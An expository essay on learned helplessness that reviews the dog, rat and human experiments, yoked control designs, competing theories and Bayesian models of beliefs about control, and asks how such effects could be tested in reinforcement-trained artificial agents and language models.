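# Learned helplessness and beliefs about control in artificial agents

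## Learned helplessness and what it would mean for an artificial agent

Learned helplessness is a failure to act, or to learn, that follows exposure to outcomes the subject could not control. The idea comes from experiments on dogs. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped dogs into a harness and gave them a series of electric shocks. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads, while for others the panel did nothing. A day later, each dog was put in a box where it could end the shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to jump, but most of the others rarely escaped.

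Seligman and Maier thought these dogs had learned that nothing they did affected when the shocks ended, and then applied that lesson in a box where it was false. Psychologists have disputed this explanation ever since, and two of its original defenders have largely abandoned it. An artificial agent trained by trial and error also changes in response to the outcomes of its actions, so we can ask whether it could come to treat those actions as useless and keep doing so where they would work. Agents stop trying for many reasons, often mundane ones, so it helps to define learned helplessness in an agent before looking for it.

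### What control means

In ordinary speech, having control means roughly getting what one wants. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, defined it more narrowly, with two probabilities: the chance of an outcome if the subject performs some act, and the chance of the same outcome if it does not. If the two differ, the subject has control over the outcome. If they are equal for every act available, the outcome is uncontrollable. The gap between them measures how much control there is:

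ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | not act)

A negative gap is control too, since the subject can then make the outcome likelier by holding still.

Some invented numbers show how far this is from simply doing well. Suppose an agent acts on 100 occasions and does nothing on another 100. In the first case reward is frequent but uncontrollable:

| | Reward | No reward | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
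| Acts | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Does nothing | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

In the second case reward is rare but controllable:

| | Reward | No reward | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 100 | 0.00 |

The agent with frequent reward collects 160 rewards but has no control over them (ΔP = 0). The agent with rare reward collects 20, but it has to act to get each one (ΔP = 0.2). If each action carries a small penalty, the first agent should never act, because its rewards arrive anyway. The second should act every time, as long as the penalty is less than a fifth of a reward's value.

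An agent that looked only at the top row of each table would get this backwards, because acting is followed by a good outcome 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. This problem was central to the dispute with the learning theory of the time. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reports that behaviourists held that animals learn from pairings of a response with a reward. An animal that learned only in that way could not tell an outcome it caused from one that merely happened at the same moment.

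The definition is always relative to a particular outcome. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, point out that a rat able to bring about everything except the end of the shock has little control that matters to it. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* treats controllability more broadly, as how quickly, reliably and easily actions lead to desired outcomes. The two-probability definition leaves out speed and effort, but it is the one an experimenter can switch on and off while holding everything else constant.

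### Why the experiment needs three groups

Psychologists use a triadic design to separate the effects of lacking control from the effects of the outcomes themselves. One group receives outcomes it can control. A second, yoked group receives the same outcomes but cannot affect them. In the 1967 experiment on dogs, each shock to the yoked group lasted as long as the average shock to the group with control on that trial; later experiments on rats matched animals one to one. A third group is not exposed to the outcomes. All three groups then face the same test, in which every subject has control.

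The yoked group and the group that had control received the same shocks, so comparing them isolates the effect of control. Comparing the yoked group with the unexposed group shows whether shocks without control did any harm. If animals that had control do as well as unexposed ones, the shocks alone cannot explain the yoked group's failure. As the word "helplessness" implies, the yoked dogs did worse than both other groups, which did about equally well.

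A learned helplessness experiment is hard to interpret if it leaves out a comparison group. Baratta and colleagues note that rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less on their wheels after shocks, whether or not they could escape them, so these changes do not depend on whether the rats had control. An experiment that compared only inescapably shocked rats with unshocked rats could not have shown this, and the changes would have looked like helplessness.

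The unexposed group matters just as much, because without it a benefit of having control can look like helplessness. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a language model. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards, but the rewards depended on only one copy's answers. That copy later learned a new task faster than its yoked twin. The yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had done no reward learning, so most of the gap was a benefit of having control.

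Yoking has a known flaw. The psychologist Russell Church objected in the 1960s that the two animals in a pair are different individuals, and that the timing of the outcomes suits the one whose presses set it. Maier and Seligman replied that this is a problem for experiments that use the yoked animal as a baseline, whereas they were studying the yoked animal itself. Schulz still counts the mismatch as a weakness that testing more pairs would not fix. Using identical copies of an agent does fix it, at least at first. The copies then diverge even though they receive the same rewards, because the one with control soon settles on whatever earns rewards and practises it a lot, while the yoked copy practises something else.

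### What lack of control is not

Lack of control tends to arrive in bad company, and it is easy to blame it for what its companions did.

Dogs that could stop the shocks received just as many as dogs that could not, yet they learned normally afterwards, so the shocks alone did not cause helplessness. Good outcomes can also be uncontrollable. Maier and Seligman describe pigeons that received free food whatever they did and were later slow to learn to work for it. Critics of the first such experiment suspected that the birds had just learned to stand by the grain hopper. A follow-up that addressed part of this objection got the same result, so the effect is plausible but still open to dispute.

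Rare reward is harder to separate from learned helplessness, and the human evidence conflicts. A person may stop exploring because nothing they do matters, because exploring brings little reward on average, or because it is rarely rewarded, even if the rewards are large, as in a lottery. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2014) compared these explanations and found that how often exploring was rewarded was a better predictor of exploration than perceived control or average reward.

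Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, found nearly the reverse. Their 93 participants moved sliders in an online game to steer a target into a zone that earned points. During training, participants had either strong or weak influence on the target, and the zone was either wide or narrow. Everyone had strong influence in the later test, but people whose influence had been weak in training intervened less. The width of the zone made no detectable difference.

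That favours control, but not decisively. Players were not yoked to one another, so those with weak influence may well have earned fewer points in training. Hew and Bramley also acknowledge that their low-control condition was noisier. The zone stayed the same width throughout, so the experiment could not show how a history of scarce reward affects people once reward becomes plentiful. An experiment on artificial agents that only gives one group less reward would leave the same question open.

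Events that a subject cannot control are often unpredictable too, but either condition can occur without the other. In the 1967 experiment, even the dogs that could end the shocks received them without warning and at irregular intervals. According to Maier and Seligman, giving dogs a signal before each inescapable shock does not prevent their later failure to escape. In Jay Weiss's experiments on rats, a warning light reduced signs of stress about as well as control did, according to *The Influence of Predictability and Controllability on Stress Responses*, but this does not show that predictability affects whether an animal tries to escape.

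Mathematical definitions of control can contain the same confusion. Huys and colleagues use a simplified definition, in which an agent has control when repeating an action keeps producing the same result or, in technical terms, when the outcomes of actions have low entropy. They chose it because it is easy to compute with, and they acknowledge its flaw. If every action is certain to lead to the same outcome, the world is perfectly predictable but the agent has no control over it.

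### Where an artificial agent keeps its past

An artificial agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. In reinforcement learning, designers assign a number, the reward, to what happens, and training adjusts the policy so that actions with better results than usual become more likely. A bad outcome is one with a low reward, and the setup doesn't require the agent to feel anything. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and as an agent it acts through that text, for example by giving an answer or issuing a command to a computer.

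A dog's history is in its brain, and nobody can erase one part of it cleanly and keep the rest. An artificial agent can keep its history in three places:

- The weights are the network's numerical parameters. Training changes them, and they then stay as they are until someone trains the network again.
- The recurrent state is activity that some networks carry forward from one step to the next. Designers usually reset it at the end of an episode, meaning one run through a task.
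- The context is the text that a language model receives as input: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier commands. Delete the text and that part of the history is gone.

Whether learned helplessness can persist depends on where the agent stores the effects of its experience. Long training on rewards unrelated to the agent's actions may change its weights, and the effect could appear weeks later in its behavior or in its plasticity, which is how fast it learns from further training. In ordinary use, a language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so if it gives up after twenty failed commands, it is responding to text it can still read. A recurrent network is an intermediate case. Its weights may be fixed, but earlier training on many different tasks can shape them so that the network's activity tracks how much its actions matter in the current episode.

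An experimenter therefore has to decide which of these to carry into the test and clear the others. Schulz kept only the weights, emptying the prompt and resetting the optimizer, the part of the training software that sets the size of each update based partly on a running record of earlier ones. That record belongs more to the training equipment than to the agent, but it could still have carried effects of past training into the test.

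### What a full analogue would need

People already apply the term freely to language models. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) analyses refusals in terms of learned helplessness, with the model ceasing to attempt certain answers because training on human feedback doesn't reward them. The paper offers "learned incapacity" as a metaphor, and it can only be a metaphor because reward in that kind of training depends on what the model does. If declining earns more reward than answering, ΔP is not zero, and the model has learned to use the control it had.

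A full analogue of the animal finding would meet five conditions, all of which follow from the logic of the animal design:

1. During exposure, agents with control and agents without it receive matched outcomes.
2. The test is a task the agent could solve.
3. Agents that lacked control do worse on the test than agents that had it, and also worse than agents with no exposure.
4. The deficit does not come from a lower expected reward, a practised response that gets in the way, or a damaged capacity to learn.
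5. The deficit spreads to a different kind of task.

The task must be solvable, because otherwise helplessness can't be distinguished from inability. The dogs could jump. Maier and Seligman report that a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often bound across the box when someone opened the door on the far side. Ability is easier to check with a language model, since an experimenter can give the task to a copy that never went through the exposure.

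Ruling out other explanations, such as low expected reward, takes more work. Huys and colleagues distinguish an agent that doesn't act because the reward seems too small from one that doesn't act because it doubts that acting will bring the reward. One way to tell them apart is to raise the stakes. Stronger shocks in the box did not make helpless dogs jump, which suggests that low stakes were not the reason they stayed still.

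An agent may also fail to act out of habit. If it was penalized slightly for each useless action, it may have learned to wait, and may go on waiting in the test. Critics made the same suggestion about rats, which might have learned to freeze. In *From Helplessness to Hope*, Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000) describe a test of this idea in which rats had to hold back a movement to escape. Rats with a history of uncontrollable shock kept moving and failed, whereas a habit of freezing would have helped them. The same design should work on an agent that has learned to wait.

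Damage to learning is a particular worry with neural networks. Schulz notes that networks can lose the ability to learn new tasks after training for a long time on targets whose relation to the input keeps changing. Rewards unrelated to an agent's actions might cause similar damage. An agent damaged in this way would fail the test without having any belief about control, and it should also be slow to learn tasks that don't involve control, such as labeling pictures.

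To count as learned helplessness, the effect has to spread beyond the original task, because a narrower lesson may be correct. If pressing a panel did nothing, a dog that stops pressing that panel has made no mistake. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found a broader effect in people. Those exposed to noise they could not stop did worse on anagrams later, and those given insoluble problems later failed to escape noise. A similar result in an artificial agent would be evidence of an efficacy belief, an internal state that acts as an estimate of how much the agent's actions matter across tasks. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* includes the distinction between narrow and broad lessons in a computational model, which has one quantity for control in a given context and another for control regardless of context.

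These conditions are hard to meet. The 1967 experiment does not meet them on its own, because both phases used shock, and Seligman and Maier themselves thought the shock led the dogs to apply what they had learned in the harness to the box. Meeting the conditions would establish a pattern of behaviour, but showing that the agent had learned it was powerless would require separate evidence. Baratta and colleagues now argue that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, and that an animal that has control learns that it does.

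An agent that meets only some of these criteria may still be informative. Schulz's yoked copies were not helpless, but the way rewards had been assigned did have a lasting effect. A language model that quits after ten rejections in one conversation has still failed a user whose problem needed an eleventh attempt, even if there is no yoked copy for comparison.

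## Experiments on animals and people exposed to outcomes they cannot control

Researchers first saw the failure to escape by accident. Baratta and colleagues recall that two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, had been pairing a tone with electric shocks, and that most of their dogs later failed to learn to jump a barrier in a different apparatus. In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) dropped the tone, and dogs still failed. Some dogs received 64 shocks of five seconds each and others 640 shocks of half a second, for the same total time. They suspected that the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help, but no dog in the experiment could turn the shocks off, so the shocks alone might have caused the failure.

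### Dogs with and without control

Seligman and Maier divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. One group could control the shocks, a yoked group received the same shocks without control, and the third received none. Each dog in the first two groups received 64 shocks in a harness, about 90 seconds apart, and the shocks to each yoked dog lasted 226 seconds in total. The next day, every dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier, here set at the dog's shoulder height. In each trial, the lights dimmed and, ten seconds later, a current ran through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier before the current started, or end it by jumping afterwards. It failed the trial if it had not jumped within 60 seconds of the lights dimming.

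| Experience in the harness | Average failures in 10 trials | Average time to jump | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 27.0 s | 0 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 25.9 s | 1 of 8 |
| Yoked shocks | 7.25 | 48.2 s | 6 of 8 |

Six of the eight yoked dogs failed nearly every trial and two did not, a split that the group average hides. Maier and Seligman reported a similar split among about 150 dogs given inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. Two thirds became helpless and the rest escaped normally, with none in between. About 5% of dogs that had never had inescapable shock also failed to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before the laboratory explained the difference. As support, they cited dogs raised in laboratory cages with little control over anything, which became lastingly helpless after a small amount of inescapable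 shock.

In the 1967 experiment, Seligman and Maier discarded two dogs from the group with control because they never learned to press the panel. Excluding them could have made that group look better at escaping than it was. Seligman and Maier tested one of the two in the shuttle box 48 hours later, and it escaped normally. This is weak evidence that the exclusion didn't bias the results, because Overmier and his colleague had found that even inescapably shocked dogs behave normally if they are first tested 48 hours after the shocks.

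That recovery is odd if the dogs had learned a lesson about control, especially since five of the six worst yoked dogs failed every trial again when Seligman and Maier retested them a week later. So the effect fades within two days in a dog that has not yet been in the box, but persists in a dog that has already failed there. Seligman and Maier thought a temporary emotional state might be involved, which the dog came to associate with the box.

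### Control learned beforehand

In a second experiment in the same paper, nine dogs first had ten trials in the shuttle box, where jumping ended the shock. The next day they received 64 inescapable shocks in the harness, and on the third day they went back to the box. They did about as well as nine dogs that had spent the second day in the harness without shocks. Nine others, which had not been in the box before the inescapable shocks, failed far more often and were still doing so after 40 trials. The protection that earlier control provides is called immunisation.

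The protected dogs might have done better because they were already familiar with the box. To test this, Seligman and Maier ran nine more dogs, which on their first day in the box received shocks that they could not end by jumping. These dogs later failed to escape about as often as dogs that had never been in the box, so familiarity alone was not enough to protect them.

Remembering that jumping works in that box could explain the protected dogs' behaviour there, but it less easily explains their behaviour in the harness. They pressed the panels more than dogs with no earlier training did, although pressing achieved nothing. After finding that one action worked in the box, they tried harder at a different action in the harness. The unpleasant event was the same in both places, so this is transfer between fairly similar situations.

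Later experiments on rats put more distance between the experience of control and the later stress. Baratta and colleagues describe rats that learned to stop tail shocks by turning a wheel. When another rat defeated them a week later, they did not develop the usual trouble escaping shock, even though different experimenters ran the two phases on different floors of the building. In other rats, experiencing control in adolescence still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later.

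Experimenters also reversed chronic helplessness in three dogs. They removed the barrier and dragged the dogs back and forth across the box on leashes, so that each crossing ended the shock. The dogs began to cross by themselves after 20, 35 and 50 pulls, and they kept escaping once the barrier was back. They had been able to learn all along, but while they sat still, they never found out that moving would help.

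### From noise to anagrams

Hiroto (1974) replaced shock with loud noise and found the same pattern in students. Students who were told that the test depended on chance also did worse than those who were told that it depended on skill. Students with an "external locus of control", who tend to attribute what happens to them to luck or other outside forces, did worse than students without one. Hiroto speculated that uncontrollable noise, being told that the test depends on chance, and an external locus of control all work through an expectation that one's actions make no difference.

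In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, the main test of transfer, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) crossed two kinds of exposure with two kinds of test. They divided 96 students into twelve groups of eight. Half of the students heard 45 bursts of a loud tone. Some of them could stop each burst by pressing a button four times, yoked students could not, and a third set just listened.

The other students either worked on puzzles or only looked at them. Each card showed two patterns that differed in letter, colour, size and border, and the student had to work out from feedback which feature the experimenter had picked. In the unsolvable version, the experimenter had picked no feature and said "correct" on half of the trials, in a fixed order, whatever the student chose.

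Students then faced either 20 bursts of noise that they could stop by sliding a knob, or 20 anagrams that all had their letters scrambled in the same order. The table compares the students without control with the other two groups.

| Exposure | Test with noise | Test with anagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Inescapable noise | Worse on all three measures | Worse on two of three measures |
| Unsolvable puzzles | Worse on two of three measures | No significant difference after three puzzles, worse after four |

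Practised responses are a poor explanation for the effects that carried over from one kind of task to the other. For example, learning to keep still during a noise would not interfere with unscrambling a word. Hiroto and Seligman concluded that the students had come to expect responding to be futile, and that this expectation might be the beginnings of a personality trait.

Groups of eight provide limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The puzzles affected performance on the anagrams only when Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with an extra puzzle. They acknowledge that students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment. Students may therefore have formed a broad belief only about the experimenter, for example that this experimenter sets impossible tasks.

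The groups also received different feedback. Yoking equalised the noise, but a red light signalled to students without control that they had failed to stop it, while a green light signalled to the others that they had succeeded. Students with unsolvable puzzles were told every time that their final answer was wrong. Less control therefore came with more failure, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the questionnaires, students without control said they had tried as hard as everyone else. If they were right, they had not given up, and something else was hurting their performance.

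### The theory of 1976 and its rivals

Maier and Seligman explained these findings with a three-step theory. A subject meets an outcome that does not depend on its actions, it comes to expect that this will continue, and the expectation changes its behaviour. They emphasised the expectation because it can differ from the facts. An immunised dog, for example, receives uncontrollable shocks without coming to expect that its actions will have no effect. People can also form beliefs about control just from what they are told. In experiments by David Glass and Jerome Singer, students listened to a loud mixture of speech and office machines. Some had a button that they believed would stop the noise, though the experimenters asked them not to use it. None of them pressed it, yet they later did as well as students who had been able to stop the noise.

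According to the theory, the expectation causes three deficits:

- The motivational deficit is that the subject stops trying, because trying seems pointless. In one experiment, 60% of students who had sat passively through shocks explained that they had no control, so there was no reason to try.
- The cognitive deficit is that the subject is slow to notice when an action works. About a third of the dogs with a history of inescapable shock would jump the barrier once, end the shock, and then go back to sitting through it.
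- The emotional deficit includes anxiety and signs of stress. Yoked rats, for instance, developed more and worse stomach ulcers than rats that could control the same shocks.

The cognitive deficit is the most distinctive and has its own test, in which students sorted cards under a time limit while the experimenter secretly controlled whether they finished in time. After each trial, the students estimated their chance of succeeding on the next. Those who had previously been exposed to inescapable noise barely changed their estimates after a success or failure, while the others changed theirs considerably. In a guessing game, where skill is irrelevant, the groups did not differ. This suggests that the students exposed to noise believed skill made no difference, rather than that they were generally pessimistic.

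Critics offered simpler explanations. One was that the dogs had got used to shock, but then the dogs with control should have got used to it too. Another was learned inactivity, the idea that keeping still perhaps made the shocks hurt less and the dogs had picked up the habit. Overmier and his colleague found the later failure to escape even in dogs that had received the shocks under curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles. As Seligman and Maier pointed out, any reward for inactivity would then have to act on something deeper than the muscles. This strains the explanation but doesn't quite rule it out, and the students' trouble with anagrams is stronger evidence against it.

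The rival explanation that has held up best is that uncontrollable shock is a severe stress that uses up a chemical the brain needs to start movements. Researchers found that inescapable shock lowered levels of one candidate, norepinephrine, in part of the brainstem. A temporary shortage explains much better than a learned expectation why dogs recover within two days, but it explains little about students who have failed at puzzles.

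For years experimenters could barely produce helplessness in rats. It appeared reliably only when escape was fairly demanding, as when a rat had to press a lever three times, or cross the box and come back. Maier and Seligman reported that rats, unlike dogs, did not recover, and still failed to escape a week after a single session. Baratta and colleagues, who include Maier and Seligman, now say the effect lasts two or three days.

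### The theory turned around

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their earlier theory, concluding that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events and that animals learn control.

The argument comes from neuroscience research, mostly on male rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. The chemical serotonin, released by these cells, increases fear and inhibits escape. When the rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this control and reduces the raphe cells' activity. Without that inhibition, the cells stay oversensitive for a few days, which explains why the effect wears off.

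Baratta and colleagues describe two experiments indicating that activity in the prefrontal area causes the protection and is not merely correlated with it. In one, researchers silenced the area while rats could control shocks by turning a wheel. The rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but later they failed to escape, just like rats that had never had control. In the other, researchers used a drug to activate the area during inescapable shock, and the rats escaped well afterwards. The brain's signal of control protected the rats whether or not it was accurate.

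Female rats learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but doing so does not protect them. They appear to learn it as a habit, using a brain circuit that does not track whether the action causes the outcome. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal area, females shifted to the circuit that does track this, and control then protected them too. An animal can therefore control an outcome without learning that its action causes it, and so without being protected later.

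Not everyone accepts the reversal. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) welcomes the neuroscience but argues that the evidence does not justify denying that helplessness is learned. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025), a review of the field, still describes animals learning from repeated failure that effort is useless. Older data give this view some support. Maier and Seligman reported in 1976 that rats given four sessions of inescapable shock soon after weaning still failed to escape at 90 days of age. Cells that stay oversensitive for only a few days cannot by themselves explain an effect that lasts this long.

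It is surprisingly hard to tell the two versions apart with the classic experiment. Both predict that yoked animals will do worse than unexposed ones after prolonged shock, either because they have learned that nothing works or because the shock has made them passive. They come apart when the uncontrollable outcomes are harmless:

| Theory | Yoked compared with unexposed, after prolonged shock | Yoked compared with unexposed, after free rewards |
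|---|---|---|
| 1976: lack of control is learned | Worse | Worse |
| 2016: passivity is the default, control is learned | Worse | No worse |

The entry at the bottom right follows from tying passivity to prolonged aversive events. Baratta and colleagues recall that the original theory did predict harm from free food. The pigeons that were slow to work for food after getting it free fit the 1976 version, if one accepts that experiment. The students given unsolvable puzzles seem to fit it too, since nobody shocked them, but they found the experience more frustrating than other students found inescapable noise, so it was hardly neutral.

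Other evidence supports the idea that control itself has a lasting effect. Baratta and colleagues had rats compete for the one warm spot in a cold cage. Rats that had earlier controlled shocks held the spot longer than unshocked rats, while yoked rats did not differ from unshocked rats. The immunised dogs' extra effort in the harness looks similar. However, activating the prefrontal area without any shock did not protect rats later, so it is uncertain whether control over pleasant outcomes alone would have the same benefit.

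An artificial agent has no raphe nucleus, so the default passivity in the 2016 account has no obvious counterpart. The learned parts of both theories could still apply. If yoked agents learn that their actions make no difference, they should perform worse than unexposed agents. If agents with control learn that their actions do make a difference, they should perform better than both other groups.

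### Control or frequent reward

Both versions assume that control is what matters. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* challenged this with a game that 120 students each played for 100 trials. They pressed keys one at a time from a grid of 120. Players lost 1 point for trying a new key and earned 11 points with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 1, depending on their group. They earned nothing from a key they had already tried. Yoked players received rewards that depended on another player's choices for the first 50 trials, then regained control.

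Exploring was always worth it for players with control, but not equally so. With probability p of a reward, the average gain from a new key is 11p − 1 points:

- At p = 0.1 the gain was 0.1 points. Both groups fell from exploring on about 70% of trials to about 40%, whether or not they had always had control.
- At p = 0.2 it was 1.2 points. Players with control kept exploring on about 70% of trials. Yoked players dropped to about 40% and stayed lower after regaining control, although by the last 25 trials the difference was no longer statistically significant (p-value 0.09).
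- At p = 1 it was 10 points. Yoked players explored less while they lacked control, but caught up as soon as they regained it.

Helplessness therefore appeared only in the middle condition. Teodorescu and Erev measured beliefs about control indirectly, by having players predict the outcomes of someone else's choices and checking how much the predictions varied with the choice. By this measure, yoked players saw less control than the others only at p = 1, where they were not helpless afterwards. When asked directly, players in all groups gave similar ratings of control.

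Teodorescu and Erev suggest that people decide whether to explore by recalling a few past attempts. Suppose a player recalls three. If one attempt in ten is rewarded, the chance that all three were failures is 0.9³, about 73%. At one in five it is about 51%, and if every attempt is rewarded it is zero. Such a player will often quit when rewards are rare, even if the rewards are large enough to justify continuing. *On the decision to explore new alternatives* found the same sensitivity to frequency in a related task. People explored too little when exploring occasionally brought a treasure, and too much when it occasionally brought a disaster.

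This is good evidence that frequency matters, but weaker evidence that control does not. At p = 0.1, a player who stopped exploring lost only a tenth of a point per trial, so quitting was barely a mistake. At p = 0.2, both groups faced the same odds after the halfway point, yet the yoked players still explored less, so something about their earlier experience without control still affected them. The null result for beliefs comes from groups of 20, and Teodorescu and Erev thought the direct ratings were too insensitive to explain what players did.

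Hew and Bramley, using the slider game described earlier, concluded in favor of control. Players had three training rounds and three test rounds, each with 30 steps. They lost 1 point for each step in which they moved a slider and gained 5 for each step the target was in the zone. In the strong-control condition, sliders had a steady effect on the target. In the weak-control condition, the effect varied from step to step and was a quarter as strong on average. The zone was either narrow or twice as wide.

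Players with different histories of control differed by an estimated 4.6 interventions per test round (p = 0.010), while players with wide and narrow zones differed by 0.7 (p = 0.696). Whether a player had correctly identified a causal link between the sliders did not help predict the number of interventions either. Players with narrow zones were better at identifying these links, perhaps because they could not rely on luck.

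The players were not yoked, and those with weak control were indeed rewarded less often. Hew and Bramley classified every intervention in training by whether the target ended up in the zone and whether it would have done so anyway. Adding up their counts gives the share of interventions that a reward followed:

| Control in training | Wide zone | Narrow zone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28% | 17% |
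| Weak | 10% | 5% |

The frequency of success alone does not explain the result. Players with weak control had fewer successes to remember, so a small-sample explanation would predict that they intervene less. But it would predict the same for players with narrow zones, who did not intervene less. The experiment still cannot show how much of the gap is due to control.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Teodorescu and Erev varied the chance of reward tenfold, from rare to certain. The slider experiment only doubled the width of a zone, a much milder change whose effect could easily be too small to detect in 93 people. Teodorescu and Erev's middle condition, with one success in five, is the closest to the slider game with strong control, and in that condition they also found that a history without control reduced later effort. The games also differ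 in that trying a new key is a single gamble, whereas keeping a target in place takes constant small corrections, which may depend more on a sense of how one's actions affect the outcome.

Passivity in the slider game may also have been partly sensible. Players with a history of weak control and a narrow zone did not score significantly better in the test than a simulated player who never touched the sliders. They would have scored higher with more skill, but at their actual skill level, doing less may have lowered their scores only a little.

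Like the grid of keys, the slider game provides evidence against the idea that a conscious belief in one's own powerlessness causes learned helplessness. Players with weak control rated their control at 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.5 for the others. But once Hew and Bramley knew which training a player had received, knowing the player's rating did not help them predict how often the player would act.

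## Bayesian models of helplessness: a prior about control carried into new tasks

Maier and Seligman's 1976 theory rests on an expectation that acting won't matter, but it doesn't specify how strong the expectation should be after 64 shocks, how far it should spread, or how much good experience it would take to undo it. Bayesian models quantify all three. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives to something before seeing evidence, and uses the evidence to update the prior to a posterior. The posterior from one situation can become the prior for the next. On this view, helplessness is a prior that acting is unlikely to matter.

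Quentin Huys formalized control in this way in a doctoral thesis, *Reinforcers and control* (2007). *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (2009), by Huys and Peter Dayan, then presented a general theory that treats controllability as a feature of the agent's prior over the environments it might be in. A belief that looks like a malfunction can therefore come from sound reasoning about unlucky experience. The equations below come from a simpler version, which Huys and colleagues tried out on people with depression.

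### What a formula for control has to capture

Huys and colleagues treat control as low entropy, meaning that an action's possible results are not very spread out. An action with one certain result has an entropy of zero bits, and a coin flip has one bit. To see how this shortcut can go wrong, imagine a rat that receives shocks in a cage with three levers:

| Cage | What the levers do | Entropy | Results the rat can produce | ΔP for ending the shock |
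|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each one always turns on the same light | 0 bits | 1 | 0 |
| B | One always turns on a light, one a tone, one a fan | 0 bits | 3 | 0 |
| C | One ends the shock 90% of the time, the others do nothing | 0.47 bits for the useful lever | 2 | 0.9 |

Entropy alone ranks cages A and B above cage C for control. Counting the results the rat can bring about corrects the ranking of cage A but puts cage B first. Only ΔP, which is calculated for the outcome the rat cares about, ranks cage C first.

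The shortcut is less of a problem than it appears from the table. In the model that Huys and colleagues built, each action's results are drawn independently of the others', so an agent that expects actions to be reliable also expects them to have different results. With ten equally likely results, the chance that eight perfectly reliable actions all lead to the same one is one in ten million, so the agent hardly ever expects to be in cage A. The problem in cage B doesn't arise either, because every outcome is a number of points and the agent wants more points.

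### A prior over what actions do

Suppose an agent has pulled a slot machine N times, and r came up N(r) times. The model gives this probability that the next pull pays r:

P(r) = [α / (α + N)] × B(r) + N(r) / (α + N)

B(r) is the distribution of rewards the agent expects from a machine it has never tried. Here it is flat, so every reward is equally likely. The parameter α sets how much evidence it takes to change that expectation, and it works like α imaginary pulls spread evenly over all the rewards. If α is tiny, one real pull outweighs them and the agent expects the same reward again. If α is huge, each real pull barely changes what the agent expects. Huys and colleagues define the control parameter as γ = −log α, so a high γ means a belief in high control.

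The agent then looks ahead. The value of an action is the reward it should bring now, plus the value of the best choice afterwards, given what the agent will have learned:

Q(a) = Σ P(r) × [r + max Q(next action, after seeing r)]

The sum is over all possible rewards. The second term accounts for what the agent will have learned, so trying something new has value beyond its immediate payoff.

Huys and colleagues illustrate the effect with a machine that has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, next to a machine nobody has tried. Rewards run from 1 to 5. The familiar machine has averaged 3.2 and the new one should average 3, so with a single pull left any agent should take the familiar one. With two pulls left, the best choice depends on α. Working it out for two values gives:

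| | α = 0.1 (high control) | α = 100 (low control) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new machine repeats its first reward | 93% | 21% |
| Expected total, starting with the familiar machine | 6.39 | 6.02 |
| Expected total, starting with the new machine | 6.66 | 6.01 |

The agent that believes in control explores, because if the new machine pays 5, it can collect 5 again. The other agent stays where it is, because it would see a 5 as luck and learn almost nothing from it about the next pull. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* makes the general point that an uncontrollable environment isn't worth exploring, because nobody can reliably exploit what they find there.

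This agent doesn't explore because of one number in its prior about control. It isn't damaged, has no aversion to effort, and doesn't undervalue reward.

### Hopelessness in a casino

To see whether that number varies among people, Huys and colleagues had 17 healthy volunteers and 15 people with major depression imagine walking through 100 rooms of a casino. In each room they made eight choices among slot machines that gave between 0 and 9 points, and a new machine appeared whenever they had tried all the others. Because they tried each machine only a few times, their prior beliefs could influence their choices. The machines were noisy in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the last 50.

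Guessing at random would have matched a typical choice with probability 0.37. A simple model that keeps a running average for each machine reached 0.48, and the model with a prior about control and some lookahead reached 0.54. So people seemed to consider how repeatable the rewards were. Participants who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected noisier machines, and this link was much stronger in the second half.

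Huys and colleagues see a parallel there with learned helplessness, in which a history without control causes harm once control is available. The parallel is loose. Believing that machines are noisy does no harm in a room where they are noisy, so the belief may just have been easier to detect later. Everyone also went through the noisy rooms first, so there was no comparison group to show whether those rooms changed anyone's prior. The experiment does suggest that people differ in a prior of this kind, and that the differences are related to what they say about their own prospects.

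### From one situation to the next

A belief that one cannot control slot machines counts as helplessness only if it carries over to other situations. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) modeled this transfer in *Learned helplessness and generalization*. In their hierarchical model, an agent learns what a particular action does, how controllable the present situation is, and how controllable situations tend to be. Evidence about actions informs its estimate of control in the present situation, which in turn informs its belief about situations in general. When the agent enters a new situation, it knows nothing about the available actions, but it brings that general belief with it.

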